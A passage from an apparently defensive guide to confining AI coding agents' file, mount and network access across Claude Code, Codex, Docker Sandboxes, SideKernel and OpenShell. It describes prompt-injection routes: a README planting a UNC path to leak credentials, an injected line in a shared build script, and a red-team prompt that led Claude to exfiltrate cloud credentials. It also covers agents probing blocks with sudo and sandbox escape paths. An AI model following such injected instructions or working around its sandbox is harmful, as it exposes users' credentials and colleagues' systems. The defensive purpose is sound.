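The block applies if any settings file turns it on, so a project can turn it on for everyone who works on the code but can't turn it off for a user who wants it. While the block is on, Claude Code also ignores project settings that would let sandboxed commands read more paths. Otherwise a hostile repository could make Alice's home directory readable again through a settings file she never read.

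However, Anthropic says that on a computer with no centrally managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login, a mod (a type of add-on) that the user has installed can approve a command that the block would otherwise hold for the user's approval.

In some cases, the block also doesn't apply to sandboxed commands, though the file tools still enforce it. Alice can check by asking Claude to run a command that lists `/home/bob`. She has to ask Claude because commands she types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

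### Paths that contact another computer

With some paths, just checking whether a file exists can do harm. Suppose Bob runs Claude Code on a Windows laptop, and a README contains a malicious instruction to open a file at the UNC path `\\server\share`, on a server the attacker controls. Windows has to connect to the server to find out whether the file exists, and it normally tries to log in as the current user.

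In the older NTLM login protocol, Windows sends a value computed from Bob's password, not the password itself. It sends this value even if the file named in the README doesn't exist. The attacker can test password guesses against the value, or pass the login attempt on to another server that accepts it and then use Bob's account there.

Some Linux and macOS systems have a similar feature at `/net`. Looking up `/net/fileserver/notes.txt` makes the system contact `fileserver` and mount the folders it shares over NFS. NFS usually sends no password, so the lookup reveals less than it would on Windows. An attacker could still use it to make the computer contact a machine of their choice and read files from that machine.

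Limits on the sandbox's network access don't apply to reads by the file tools, which run outside the sandbox. Claude Code therefore has a separate permission prompt for these reads. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.292, this prompt appears even if the user has approved the whole Read tool or has a hook (a script of their own) that approves the call. That makes sense because someone who approves all reads is probably thinking about files, not about which computers the reads will contact.

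The result depends on the permission mode:

- In auto mode, the prompt goes to the user, and the model that normally reviews actions doesn't decide.
- In `dontAsk` mode, which never prompts, Claude Code denies the read.
- In `bypassPermissions` mode, the read goes ahead without this prompt. The same is true of plan mode in a terminal session where the user has made bypass available.

Anthropic recommends `bypassPermissions` only for containers and virtual machines. Someone who uses it on an ordinary Windows desktop loses this protection along with the other prompts.

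A separate check covers shell commands. In Manual mode on Windows, Claude Code prompts for approval before running even a read-only command if one of its arguments is a UNC path. The check can't detect a path that a script builds while running.

#### Mapped drives and local mounts

Claude Code doesn't accept most network paths as working directories. On Windows, Anthropic tells users to map the share to a drive letter and add the drive when they start Claude Code. On macOS and Linux, they can mount the share under a folder such as `/Volumes` or `/mnt`. Reading files through the mapped drive or mounted folder doesn't trigger the network-path prompt.

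The agent reaches the same files through `Z:`, but it can no longer choose the server. A person has already connected `Z:` to one machine and logged in there, so a path starting with `Z:\` leads to that machine no matter what an injected instruction adds to it.

Using a drive letter prevents only credential leaks. If `Z:` is the team share, adding it as a working directory also lets the agent edit the build script, subject to the usual permission settings. A user who needs only one project on the share should add that project's folder instead of the whole drive.

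### Other ways to block reads

#### Codex permission profiles

The Claude Code block denies reads of the places where user files usually are. A Codex permission profile can instead deny the entire disk and list what commands may read. OpenAI's example sets `:root`, the top of the disk, to `deny` and `:minimal`, which Codex fills in with the system locations that common tools need, to `read`. It also makes the workspace writable.

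This approach is safer on a computer with an unusual layout. It would block Alice's `/data` disk, and any disk an administrator adds later, without her having to list them. If she forgets to allow a folder that her tools need, her build fails, whereas a folder missing from Claude Code's list of blocked folders stays readable without any warning.

In Codex, `deny` blocks both reading and writing. If two rules name the same path, `deny` overrides `write`, and `write` overrides `read`. On Windows, profiles can name drive letters and UNC paths. The weaker of the two Windows sandboxes can't enforce every combination of read and write rules, and Codex refuses to use a profile it can't enforce.

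Wildcard rules are less dependable. Outside macOS, Codex looks for files that match a pattern such as `**/*.env` before the sandbox starts, and the user may have to limit how many folders deep it searches. The rule could miss secret files that are below that depth or added later. A rule for a whole folder avoids this problem.

#### Claude Desktop's folder list

Claude Desktop gives the agent access to a folder only when the user attaches it to a session. In Claude Desktop on 3P, a version for use with third-party services, administrators can also restrict which folders users attach, according to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*. If administrators don't set a list of allowed folders, users can attach any folder they can open. If the list is empty, users can't attach any folders.

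Claude Desktop checks where a path really leads, so nobody can use a link inside an approved folder to attach something outside it. Within an attached folder, the agent can read and change everything that the user can, so an administrator who approves a large shared folder approves all of its contents.

On Windows, only the user can attach a network drive, through the folder picker. Anthropic calls this a security boundary. Shell commands run in a virtual machine that can't reach network shares, but the file tools can edit files on an attached drive, which would be enough to change the team's build script. On macOS, Claude Desktop treats a network mount under `/Volumes` as a local folder.

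#### macOS privacy permissions

macOS has its own protection for some of these locations. Since Catalina, released in 2019, an app needs the user's permission before it can open files on a removable or network volume. The same applies to the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders.

macOS grants this permission to an app, and it normally counts a command-line agent as part of the terminal that started it. If Alice has let her terminal open files on USB sticks, an agent she starts there can open them too. A terminal with Full Disk Access, which many developers grant to stop the prompts, can open them without a prompt. These controls are useful against an unfamiliar app but don't distinguish Alice's own commands from the agent's.

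According to Anthropic, Claude Code's background sessions on macOS run under a separate host process, which requests its own access to the protected folders. A read can therefore fail in a background session even though it works in Alice's terminal.

#### A sandbox for shared clusters

On research clusters, many users share the same machines and the large network folders that hold their data. The agent-sandbox project wraps coding agents on these systems. According to its *Security Policy*, commands can open only the paths that the configuration allows, which hides other users' folders on the shared storage.

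The wrapper also hides information about other users by restricting the account list in `/etc/passwd`, the organisation's staff directory, and the lists of other people's running processes and queued jobs. An attacker could use these to learn who works on what and where their files are. Claude Code's read block leaves `/etc` readable, so a command on Alice's workstation can still reveal that Bob has an account.

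On a cluster, the job scheduler is another way out of the sandbox, because a submitted job can run on a different machine, where the first machine's sandbox has no effect. The project therefore passes each job through a program that checks the request and starts the job inside the same kind of sandbox.

How well this blocking works depends on which Linux feature enforces it. With Bubblewrap, a blocked folder appears not to exist, while with Landlock, a command gets a "permission denied" error, which reveals that something is there. More importantly, the project's Landlock version can't stop commands from contacting services outside the sandbox, and some of those services will start programs on request. The *Security Policy* rates job control and several other protections as "none" under Landlock and recommends Bubblewrap or Firejail, another Linux sandbox, where the job limits matter.

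The project leaves the network open and describes itself as best-effort, with no guarantees. If a user gives the agent access to `~/.ssh`, the agent can log in to another machine, or back in to the same one, and get an unsandboxed shell. On a cluster, the other limits therefore depend on hiding the SSH key from the agent.

### How path rules work with mounts and links

A rule names a path, but attaching a disk or creating a link can change which files that path leads to. Sandboxes differ in how they handle this.

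#### Disks mounted inside a folder

Linux can make a folder available at a second location with or without the drives and shares mounted inside it. Bubblewrap includes them, so attaching the whole directory tree as read-only also makes the share, the USB stick and the second disk read-only.

The same behaviour can work against Alice if she mounts the team share at `/home/alice/app/shared`. When the sandbox makes her project writable, it makes the share writable too. A read block doesn't help, because the share is inside the workspace. She would have to add a rule for that subfolder or mount the share somewhere else.

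#### Drives plugged in during a session

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex set up the sandbox again for each command. If Alice plugs in a USB stick between two commands, it is already mounted when the next command starts, and the sandbox's usual rules apply to it.

Drives are harder to protect from a command that runs for hours, such as a development server. Bubblewrap lets new mounts from the main system appear inside a running sandbox, but the read-only setting applies only to mounts present at the start. A USB stick plugged in later can appear with its normal write access, so write confinement alone may not protect it.

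Blocking the parent folder is the better defence. A sandbox can hide `/run/media` by placing an empty folder over it, so the sandboxed command can't reach a USB stick mounted there later. This works only if `/run/media` exists when the command starts, and some systems don't create it until the first drive is mounted.

According to the cluster project's *Security Policy*, versions before 0.12.0 skipped any rule blocking a file that didn't exist yet, so the file was unprotected if it appeared later. The sandbox now creates an empty placeholder for the missing file, or refuses to start if it can't.

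On macOS, Seatbelt checks the path against its rules each time a command opens a file, so a rule for `/Volumes` covers a drive no matter when it is mounted.

#### Landlock and bind mounts

A bind mount makes an existing folder appear at a second path. Landlock attaches its rules to the folder itself, so a rule made through one path also applies at the other. When a command opens a file, Landlock checks the folders above it, including those above the point where a disk is mounted. So if the rules allow reading everywhere but writing only in the workspace, a command can read a USB stick mounted while it is running but cannot write to it.

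Landlock rules can only grant access, so a sandbox that blocks Alice's home directory has to grant `/usr`, `/etc`, the other system folders and the project individually, without granting `/home`. A new disk is then unreadable unless it is mounted inside one of the granted folders.

An overlay filesystem combines several folders into one view. Landlock treats that view as separate from the folders behind it, so a rule for one doesn't apply to the other.

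#### Symbolic links

A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. If a project contains a link called `key` that points to Alice's SSH key, a program that checks only the name will treat it as an ordinary project file.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file tools check both the path the agent asked for and where that path leads. An allow rule applies only if it matches both, while a deny rule applies if it matches either. When the tool opens the file, it checks that the path still leads to the approved place, in case something changed the link after the first check.

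In a sandbox built from mounts, the operating system follows the link inside the command's restricted view. If that view hides `~/.ssh`, the command can't reach it through the link. But the sandbox's designers still have to account for links when they place the blocks. The cluster project found that blocking a file's real location could miss an attempt to open the file through a linked parent folder, so it now blocks both paths.

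### A rule set for Alice's workstation

The settings below hide Alice's home directory and the other user locations from Claude Code but leave the project accessible. Alice puts them in her own settings file, `~/.claude/settings.json`, and starts Claude Code in `/home/alice/app`.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories": true,
    "blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories": true
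  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["/data"],
      "allowRead": ["/data/datasets", "~/.nvm"]
    }
  }
}
```

The read block hides most locations, and the `/data` rule also hides the second disk. The narrower rule for `/data/datasets` reopens the one folder her tests use, and `~/.nvm` contains her installed copies of Node.js.

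The write setting is for the file tools, which the sandbox doesn't confine. Without it, whether the agent could overwrite the build script on the share would depend on the permission mode. According to Anthropic, this setting needs version 2.1.314 or later.

The other two sandbox settings stop Claude Code from running commands without protection. `failIfUnavailable` makes it exit if the sandbox can't start. By default, it would continue without one. `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is set to `false` so the agent can't ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox.

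By Anthropic's documented rules, the result for each location should be as follows.

| Location | Shell commands | File tools |
|---|---|---|
| The project, `/home/alice/app` | Read and write, except protected files | Read and write, subject to the permission mode |
| Alice's SSH key | No access | No access |
| Bob's home directory | No access | No access |
| The team share | No access | No access |
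| The USB stick | No access | No access |
| Old backups on `/data` | No access | No access |
| `/data/datasets` | Read | No access |

The last row may surprise her because the `allowRead` rule applies to the sandbox but not to the file tools, so her tests can load a dataset that Claude can't open directly. If she adds the folder as a working directory, her tests and Claude's file tools can both read and change it. If the folder holds the only copy of a dataset, she should leave the rule as it is and let Claude inspect the data through a command.

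The read block only partly protects the build server, which isn't a folder. The block stops commands from reading Alice's key file. But if she has already unlocked the key for the day, another program holds it in memory and will use it for any command that can contact that program. On Linux, Claude Code can block this contact with the optional seccomp filter. Limits on network connections are a further defence.

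In Codex, Alice could get much the same result for shell commands by denying `:root` and allowing reads of `:minimal`, `/data/datasets` and `~/.nvm`. She wouldn't need a rule for the rest of `/data`.

### Does a read block break development tools?

Alice's rule set already contains an exception for Node.js. Other projects will need more exceptions because many tools keep settings and caches in the home directory, and a missing exception can break a build.

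That problem is almost entirely limited to Alice's own home directory, so she can block reads of other accounts, the share, removable drives and old backups with very little risk to her builds, even if she leaves her home directory readable. Leaving it readable would still expose her SSH key, so she should at least block `~/.ssh` and any other credential files she knows of.

A block on reading the home directory can have a short list of exceptions. The software company makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* blocks the whole directory because Claude usually doesn't need to read `~/Documents`. A change note, makandra's *Updated*, shows that the configuration reopens the folders of two version managers, `~/.rbenv` for Ruby and `~/.nvm` for Node.js. Common tools also ran unmodified with reads restricted in Wang and Zheng's tests of Sandlock, which suggests that restricting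 reads is manageable.

Such lists can also contain mistakes. The makandra configuration uses `.` to mean the current project but puts the rule in the user's own settings file. According to Anthropic, `.` in that file means `~/.claude`, so the project itself would stay blocked. Anyone who copies the rule should write out the project's full path or use the read block, which reopens the working directories automatically.

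The company also runs every `git` command outside the sandbox. This avoids problems with Git's settings and keys, but it gives those commands the user's full access. Claude Code's read block already exempts the Git settings, so many users won't need such a broad exception.

Some files are harder to restrict because they contain both settings and secrets. For example, `~/.npmrc` can contain both the address of a package registry and the password for it. If Alice blocks reads of the file, installs from her company's private registry fail, but if she allows them, a malicious package can read the password. A read rule can't block only the password, but Claude Code can replace the password with a placeholder, a method that falls under network restrictions.

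An agent can also waste time on a block it doesn't understand. The cluster project's *Security Policy* reports that agents typically respond to a missing or forbidden file by trying to repair the system, for example by rerunning the command with `sudo` or installing a package. The project therefore adds a note to each agent's instructions that explains the sandbox and tells the agent to report refusals to the user. The note doesn't enforce the limits, but it can save Alice from pointless repairs when the agent only needed read access to one more folder.

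## Giving the agent a separate machine

A read block like Claude Code's covers only the places someone has listed. If Alice runs the agent in a container or a virtual machine, it starts with its own disk, which holds none of her computer's folders. Bob's home directory, the team share, the USB stick, the old backups and any disk an administrator adds later are absent unless someone attaches them.

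A separate machine usually contains the entire agent, including the file tools, MCP servers and hooks that Claude Code's built-in sandbox leaves outside, as Anthropic points out. It also has its own accounts and process list, so the agent can't learn that Bob exists. The cluster project had to hide that information piece by piece.

The agent still needs the project, though, and whatever Alice attaches for it becomes a connection back to her computer.

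### Containers and small virtual machines

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel gives a private set of files, processes and network connections. It uses namespaces, as Bubblewrap does, but normally starts from a packaged disk image instead of a view of Alice's own disk. Its programs still send their system calls to the host's kernel, which also keeps Alice's files apart from Bob's. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel may get full control of the workstation and bypass Bob's file permissions.

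A virtual machine runs its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, gives each one memory and simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel controls only that machine. To reach Alice's files, the attacker must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the program that manages the virtual machine. A microVM is a small virtual machine with a stripped-down kernel, which leaves less to attack.

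Anthropic calls a virtual machine the strongest separation available for Claude Code. Prasakis (2026) agrees in *SideKernel* that microVMs isolate better than containers, and notes that Amazon uses them to run its cloud customers' code. But Prasakis leaves open how a microVM compares with Seatbelt, which, like containers, depends on the host's kernel but enforces a specific policy there.

On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine. NVIDIA notes that kernel-level restrictions on a container apply in the virtual machine's kernel. A container therefore shares a kernel with Alice's other containers but not with macOS.

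Developers can also undo a container's isolation by accident. An agent that builds container images needs to use Docker, and developers often take the shortcut of attaching the host's Docker control socket to the agent's container. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, that would give the agent full access to the user's environment. On a shared workstation, that access would include `/home/bob`, because Docker normally runs as root and can attach any folder to a new container.

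### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes is a free product that runs each coding agent in its own microVM, with a separate copy of Docker inside. When Alice runs `sbx run claude` in `/home/alice/app`, Docker starts the virtual machine and gives it write access to that folder, at the same path as on her workstation. A command in the virtual machine that tries to list `/mnt/team` or `/home/bob` fails because neither folder exists there.

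Unlike in Codex's Linux sandbox, the agent can use `sudo` in the microVM, because root there controls only the microVM, so it can install system packages without an exception. Docker's *Default security posture* explains that no policy setting can give the agent access to the rest of the host's files.

Alice can also create a sandbox with no folder attached, which Docker calls a mountless sandbox, by leaving the path out of `sbx create`. The agent then clones the repository and pushes its work to a Git server. Leaving the path out of `sbx run` instead attaches the current folder, so she could easily share it by mistake.

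Some connections don't depend on the workspace:

- **SSH keys.** By default, Docker forwards the program that holds Alice's unlocked SSH keys into the microVM. The key files stay outside, but any process inside can use the keys to log in to the build server if the network rules allow the connection.
- **Shared skills.** Skills are instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular tasks, and Docker keeps one store of them for all of a user's sandboxes. Docker warns that a sandbox with write access can change skills that an agent in another sandbox later uses. Most of the documentation gives the default as read-only, but one diagram describes it as read-write, so Alice should set it herself or pass `--skills=off`.
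- **Local MCP servers.** These run on the host with the host's permissions, even when the agent calling them is in a microVM.
- **The clipboard.** Processes inside can put text on the host's clipboard, though they can't read what is already there. Docker advises checking it before pasting, since a command pasted into Alice's terminal runs as Alice.

### Links out of the workspace

Docker doesn't follow symbolic links that point outside the workspace, so a link to Alice's SSH key doesn't work in the microVM.

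A hard link is a second name for the same file, so it has no target path for the sandbox to check. If a file in the workspace is a hard link to one elsewhere, the agent can read and change the file under both names, and Docker says its file access policies don't prevent this.

An agent in the microVM can't create a hard link to an outside file because it can't name that file, so any such link must have been created on the host. In ordinary use, the JavaScript package manager pnpm often hard-links library files from one central store into each project, so an agent that edits such a file also changes it in Alice's other projects. Hard links work only within a single filesystem, so they can't lead from her home directory to the team share, the USB stick or the second disk.

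### SideKernel and its two boundaries

Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, at Georgia Tech. Its threat model treats the agent as an attacker who already has full control inside the sandbox, whether because of an injected instruction or the model's own error.

Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries. The south boundary lies between the sandbox and the computer it runs on, and protects that computer's programs and any files the user hasn't attached. The north boundary lies between the sandbox and every other machine, including those on the same local network. It is meant to keep attached data from leaving and to stop the agent from attacking other systems.

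On a computer set up like Alice's, the south boundary separates the agent from Bob's home directory, the USB stick and the second disk, and the north boundary separates it from the build server. The team share doesn't fit this division because its files are on another machine but appear as a folder on the host. If Alice attaches the share, the agent's writes pass through her computer to the file server, and blocking the sandbox's own network access won't stop them.

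Each time the user starts SideKernel, it creates a new Linux microVM with Apple's Virtualization framework. A small program inside the VM attaches the current folder and communicates with the Mac over a virtual socket. Claude Code's login details stay on the Mac, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests. When the agent needs a file from elsewhere, it runs `sk-drop`, and the user must approve the transfer on the Mac. This is safer than attaching a whole folder to provide one file.

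Prasakis accepted some risks for convenience. SideKernel automatically attaches the current folder, so the agent can read, edit or destroy anything in it. SideKernel also makes any network port opened in the microVM available on the Mac, so a hostile agent could offer a malicious service there.

The user can keep installed packages for later sandboxes by typing `save` inside the microVM. Prasakis describes no approval step for this command. An agent with full control of the microVM could presumably run `save` too and leave an altered tool for the next session, perhaps in a different project.

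Prasakis acknowledges that nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. The argument that it is secure rests on its microVM design, and Prasakis tested its features but not its resistance to attack.

### OpenShell's layers inside a container

NVIDIA's OpenShell is open-source software for running agents. According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers*, it can use Docker, Podman (another container system), Kubernetes (which manages containers across many machines) or a microVM. OpenShell never selects the microVM automatically, so most users will get a container unless they change the setting.

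OpenShell adds further limits inside the container. The agent runs under a dedicated non-root account, `sandbox`, and a seccomp filter blocks system calls that could help it escape. Landlock lets the agent read a few paths, such as `/usr`, `/lib`, `/etc` and `/var/log`, and write to others, such as `/sandbox` and `/tmp`. It denies access to everything else. NVIDIA says that a symbolic link to a denied path gives no access, and that neither the agent nor the user can change these file rules while the sandbox is running.

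Docker gives the agent full control of the microVM and relies on the hypervisor to contain it. OpenShell's container shares a kernel with the host, so OpenShell restricts the requests the agent can make to that kernel. These restrictions would also help if somebody attached the wrong folder, provided the folder appeared at a path that Landlock denies.

But if the kernel doesn't support Landlock or OpenShell can't open a listed path, OpenShell by default runs without the file restrictions, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. It records a high-severity warning, which a user might not notice. Setting `compatibility` to `hard_requirement` makes OpenShell refuse to start instead.

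OpenShell is stricter than Docker Sandboxes about mounting host folders. With Docker or Podman, an administrator has to enable these mounts before anyone can attach one, and each is read-only unless the user asks for write access. NVIDIA warns that host mounts can negate OpenShell's workspace isolation and file policy. OpenShell rejects mounts that would cover sensitive locations in the container, but NVIDIA says these checks don't make host mounts safe.

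### How a shared workspace leads back out

If the workspace is writable, an attacker can affect the host without escaping the virtual machine. As with the built-in sandboxes, the agent can write a file in the workspace that someone later runs outside the virtual machine. Besides Git hooks, build files and the agent's settings, Docker tells users to review editor tasks, which can run when Alice just opens the project, and the files that set what a build server does after a push.

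Docker Sandboxes is weaker here than the built-in sandboxes because its direct mount leaves Git hooks and the agent's settings writable, while Codex and Claude Code protect them. Docker recommends treating the changed files like work from an untrusted contributor. It also warns that `git diff` doesn't show hooks, so a developer who reviews only the diff will miss changes to them. Anthropic says users can run Claude Code's command sandbox inside a container or virtual machine, which would restore much of this protection for shell commands.

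The danger spreads further when the project lies on the team share. Suppose the team asks Alice to tidy up its build script, and she starts Docker Sandboxes in `/mnt/team`:

1. Docker attaches the share to the microVM with write access.
2. The agent reads a document containing an injected instruction and adds a line to `build.sh`.
3. Alice's workstation sends the change to the file server as an ordinary save from her account.
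4. That night, the job on the build server runs the script. Bob runs it on his laptop the next morning.
5. Alice deletes the sandbox. The microVM disappears, but the added line stays on the share.

The hypervisor works exactly as intended, yet the result is the same as it would have been without a virtual machine.

Docker's *Architecture* advises against using network drives as workspaces, but only because sending every read and write over the network slows the agent down. Alice has a better reason to follow the advice, because the agent could change files on the share that her colleagues run. Attaching only one project's folder would protect `build.sh`, but not the files they run from that folder.

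### Mounts and private clones

Alice can protect the share by choosing how the agent receives the project and how its changes come back.

| Arrangement | What the agent can read | What it can change in the host's project | How the work returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mount | The attached folder | Everything in the folder, including Git hooks | Immediately |
| Mounted worktree | One working copy of the project | Files in that copy | Immediately, and Alice makes the commits |
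| Read-only mount | The attached folder | Nothing | It doesn't |
| Private clone | The whole repository folder, including ignored files | Nothing | Alice fetches a branch and merges it |
| No host folder | Whatever it clones from a server | Nothing | The agent pushes to a Git server |

A direct mount is the most convenient because Alice sees each edit in her own editor. A read-only mount suits code reviews and reference data such as `/data/datasets`, where the agent has no reason to change the originals.

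A worktree is an extra working folder linked to an existing Git repository. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* explains that Docker attaches only that folder, so the agent can't use Git or reach the main repository's hooks. The agent can still change the Makefile and other scripts that Alice may run.

Docker's `--clone` option protects the original repository by attaching it read-only and making a separate, private clone inside the microVM for the agent to edit. The agent commits its work there, and Alice fetches the branch, compares it with her own and decides whether to merge it. Fetching doesn't change her working files or transfer Git hooks, so a hook planted in the clone stays there.

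If `/mnt/team` is a Git repository, having the agent work in a clone blocks the route to Bob. The line added to `build.sh` stays in the clone until Alice merges it, and it appears in the diff she reviews. If she misses it and merges the change, the script will still run on Bob's laptop.

Clone mode has its own gaps:

- The read-only mount includes files that Git ignores, such as a `.env` file containing a database password. Docker says clone mode protects the repository from modification, "not from inspection".
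- Docker also lets the agent push its branch directly to the team's Git server. If the build server runs every new branch automatically, it may execute the agent's code before anyone reads it. Alice can avoid this by fetching the branch and pushing it herself after a review.
- A compatibility setting for some Git programs makes the clone available without a password to other accounts on the same computer. Bob could then read the repository and its history. The default transfer method is restricted to Alice's account.

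When a Git remote is a local folder, Docker leaves it out of the clone because the microVM can't reach it. So if the team's main repository is a folder on the share, the agent can't push to it, and Alice has to transfer the changes herself.

### OpenAI's case against a throwaway machine

OpenAI rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, mainly because Codex has to work on the user's own project with their own tools. Wiesen accepts that Windows Sandbox is "a much stronger box", but objects that its separate desktop would have to be set up and would need a way to exchange files and other data with the user's machine.

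His other objection, that Windows Home lacks Windows Sandbox, applies only to that product. OpenAI supports running Codex in WSL2, which is also a virtual machine and works on Windows Home. But WSL2 can access the Windows drives by default, so it separates the agent from the user's files much less than Docker Sandboxes does.

Docker's design addresses part of the main objection. The agent edits the real project files, and their paths are the same inside and outside the sandbox, so Alice can find the locations given in error messages. Installed packages persist until she deletes the sandbox, so she doesn't have to reinstall them each day. Each sandbox takes up extra disk space and memory because it keeps its own packages and runs its own copy of Docker.

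Docker's *Why MicroVMs* argues that users can delete a sandbox that has gone wrong with "nothing to roll back on your host". That is true of a clone or a mountless sandbox, but with a direct mount, the agent's edits remain on the host after the microVM is gone. The direct mount best meets Wiesen's wish to work on the real project, but it also provides the least isolation.

Prasakis's survey suggests that setup and file sharing do trouble users. Prasakis recruited 80 people through personal contacts, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech, and 68 of them used coding agents. Of those, 26 were using an isolation tool and 7 had stopped using one. Among these 33 people, 8 complained of having to set everything up from scratch, 8 of networking problems and 7 of difficult file sharing. But 9 of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

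Of the 35 people who had never tried a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. A third of the coding-agent users surveyed worked in security, so Prasakis expects use outside the survey to be well below the 38% it found. However, the 38% may leave out some people with a built-in sandbox, because 7 of the 35 said the one in their coding agent was enough.

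Prasakis then checked five microVM products for 23 features connected with these complaints, such as whether installed packages survive a restart.

| Tests passed | SideKernel | Docker Sandboxes | Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| File sharing (9 tests) | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Networking (5 tests) | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Setting up the environment (9 tests) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Total (23 tests) | 19 | 19 | 12 |

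These results show that a microVM can provide much of the bridging Wiesen had in mind. They don't measure how easy the bridging is to use, because a product passed a test if it had the feature at all. Prasakis also designed the tests and ran them on a product of their own. All five products failed to notify programs inside the microVM when a file changed on the host, so a development server that relies on those notifications might not reload after Alice edits a file in her own editor.

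Wiesen's objection still applies to software that needs the host's operating system. SideKernel runs Linux, so it can't test native Mac apps built with Apple's SwiftUI toolkit. A developer of Windows desktop software would have the same problem in any Linux virtual machine. They would need a Windows virtual machine with the right tools installed, or a sandbox like OpenAI's that works on the computer they already use.

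## Limiting network connections and credentials

To take over another computer, an agent's commands normally need a network connection to it and a credential that it accepts. For example, someone with a stolen SSH key must still be able to connect to the build server to log in with it. It therefore makes sense to limit connections and credentials most strictly, even if the sandbox allows freer access to ordinary files. The team share is the main exception, because Alice's workstation is already connected to the file server.

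These limits also work regardless of who gave the agent its instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. All the attempts used the same prompt, so the figure isn't a general success rate. Defences based on detecting instructions the user didn't give could not catch this attack, because the employee had pasted the prompt in. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in such a case.

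The simplest limit is to keep credentials away from the agent. The hosted version of Codex first runs a setup phase, which has network access and any secrets the user has configured, to install the project's dependencies. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access. Alice's workstation holds her credentials and has to stay online, so it needs finer controls.

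### How a proxy replaces the direct route

A network allowlist names the hosts that sandboxed commands may connect to. OpenAI's first Windows sandbox showed that environment variables alone can't enforce network limits, because any program can ignore them, so Claude Code also blocks direct connections. On Linux, it runs each command in a network namespace that isn't connected to Alice's network. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, a program that makes connections on the command's behalf.

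The proxy runs on Alice's computer, outside the sandbox. Claude Code sets variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` so that tools can find it, and the proxy checks each requested hostname against the allowed and denied domains. A program can't bypass the proxy by ignoring the variables, because the proxy is its only route out of the sandbox.

Landlock can't replace the proxy because its network rules apply to TCP or UDP ports (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). A rule that opens port 443 for one website therefore opens it for every host.

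Claude Code's allowlist starts empty. What happens when a command requests a new host depends on the permission mode:

- In Manual mode, Claude Code asks Alice, who can allow the host for the session or permanently.
- In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts each command needs, and a second model reviews the list with the command. The approval ends when the command does.
- In `bypassPermissions` mode, the connection goes ahead unless the host is on the deny list.

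The `strictAllowlist` setting makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts in every mode.

If a user permanently allows Claude's WebFetch tool to read a documentation site, that site also goes on the allowlist for sandboxed commands, which could then send data to it. The allowlist doesn't limit which sites WebFetch can read.

An early version of the package behind Claude Code's sandbox didn't properly enforce an empty allowlist, which should be the strictest setting. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, sandboxed code could make outside requests if the user had listed no domains. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16.

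Codex has a similar proxy, which users turn on separately from network access. With the proxy on, commands cannot reach any outside host until someone adds a rule. Docker blocks all outgoing TCP connections from its sandboxes by default. It also applies the network policy to name lookups, which prevents a hostile program from sending out data hidden in the names it looks up.

### Three attempts to reach the build server

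Suppose the build server is called `build.corp.example` and has the private address 10.0.0.5. It serves a status page over HTTPS, accepts SSH logins and shares a folder of finished builds over SMB. Alice runs Claude Code on Linux with its sandbox enabled.

An HTTPS request from `curl`, a common download tool, goes through these steps:

1. `curl` reads `HTTPS_PROXY` and asks the proxy for a connection to `build.corp.example` on port 443.
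2. The proxy checks the name. If Alice hasn't allowed it and refuses the prompt, `curl` gets an error and nothing reaches the server.
3. If she has allowed it, the proxy looks up the address, checks that it doesn't lead back to her own workstation, and connects.
4. `curl` and the server set up encryption through that connection. The proxy passes the data along without reading it.

Plain `ssh` ignores the proxy variables and tries to connect directly, so it fails even if Alice has allowed the server. Claude Code does send Git's SSH connections through the proxy. These work on Linux once the server is allowed, but they fail on macOS because the tunnel can't authenticate to the proxy.

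The failure of plain `ssh` therefore causes inconvenience without providing protection. An allowlist entry without a port covers every port, so a hostile program written to use the proxy could request port 22, the SSH port, just as Git does. If Alice wants only the status page, she should allow `build.corp.example:443`.

A program that tries to open a new SMB connection normally connects directly to the server's port 445, so it fails like plain `ssh`. But if Alice has already mounted the server's shared folder, a command can use it without opening a connection.

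| Attempt from a sandboxed command on Linux | Server not allowed | Server allowed on all ports |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS with `curl` | Claude Code asks or refuses | Connects |
| Plain `ssh` | Fails | Fails |
| Git over SSH | Claude Code asks or refuses | Connects, but needs a usable key |
| New SMB connection | Fails | Fails |
| File on a share mounted earlier | Follows the file rules | Follows the file rules |

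The same design stops most database drivers, as well as `ping` and anything else that doesn't use TCP. Anthropic's remedy for a tool that can't use the proxy is to run it outside the sandbox, where it has Alice's full file and network access. makandra's configuration runs every `git` command this way, so the allowlist doesn't apply to them.

### Local, cloud and private addresses

Some addresses need separate treatment because they lead to services that accept requests from any program that can reach them. Loopback addresses, such as 127.0.0.1, connect to the same computer, where a database or debugger may accept connections without a password. On a rented cloud machine, the link-local address 169.254.169.254 usually leads to a metadata service, which can give programs the machine's cloud credentials. Private ranges, such as 10.0.0.0/8, contain other computers on an internal network.

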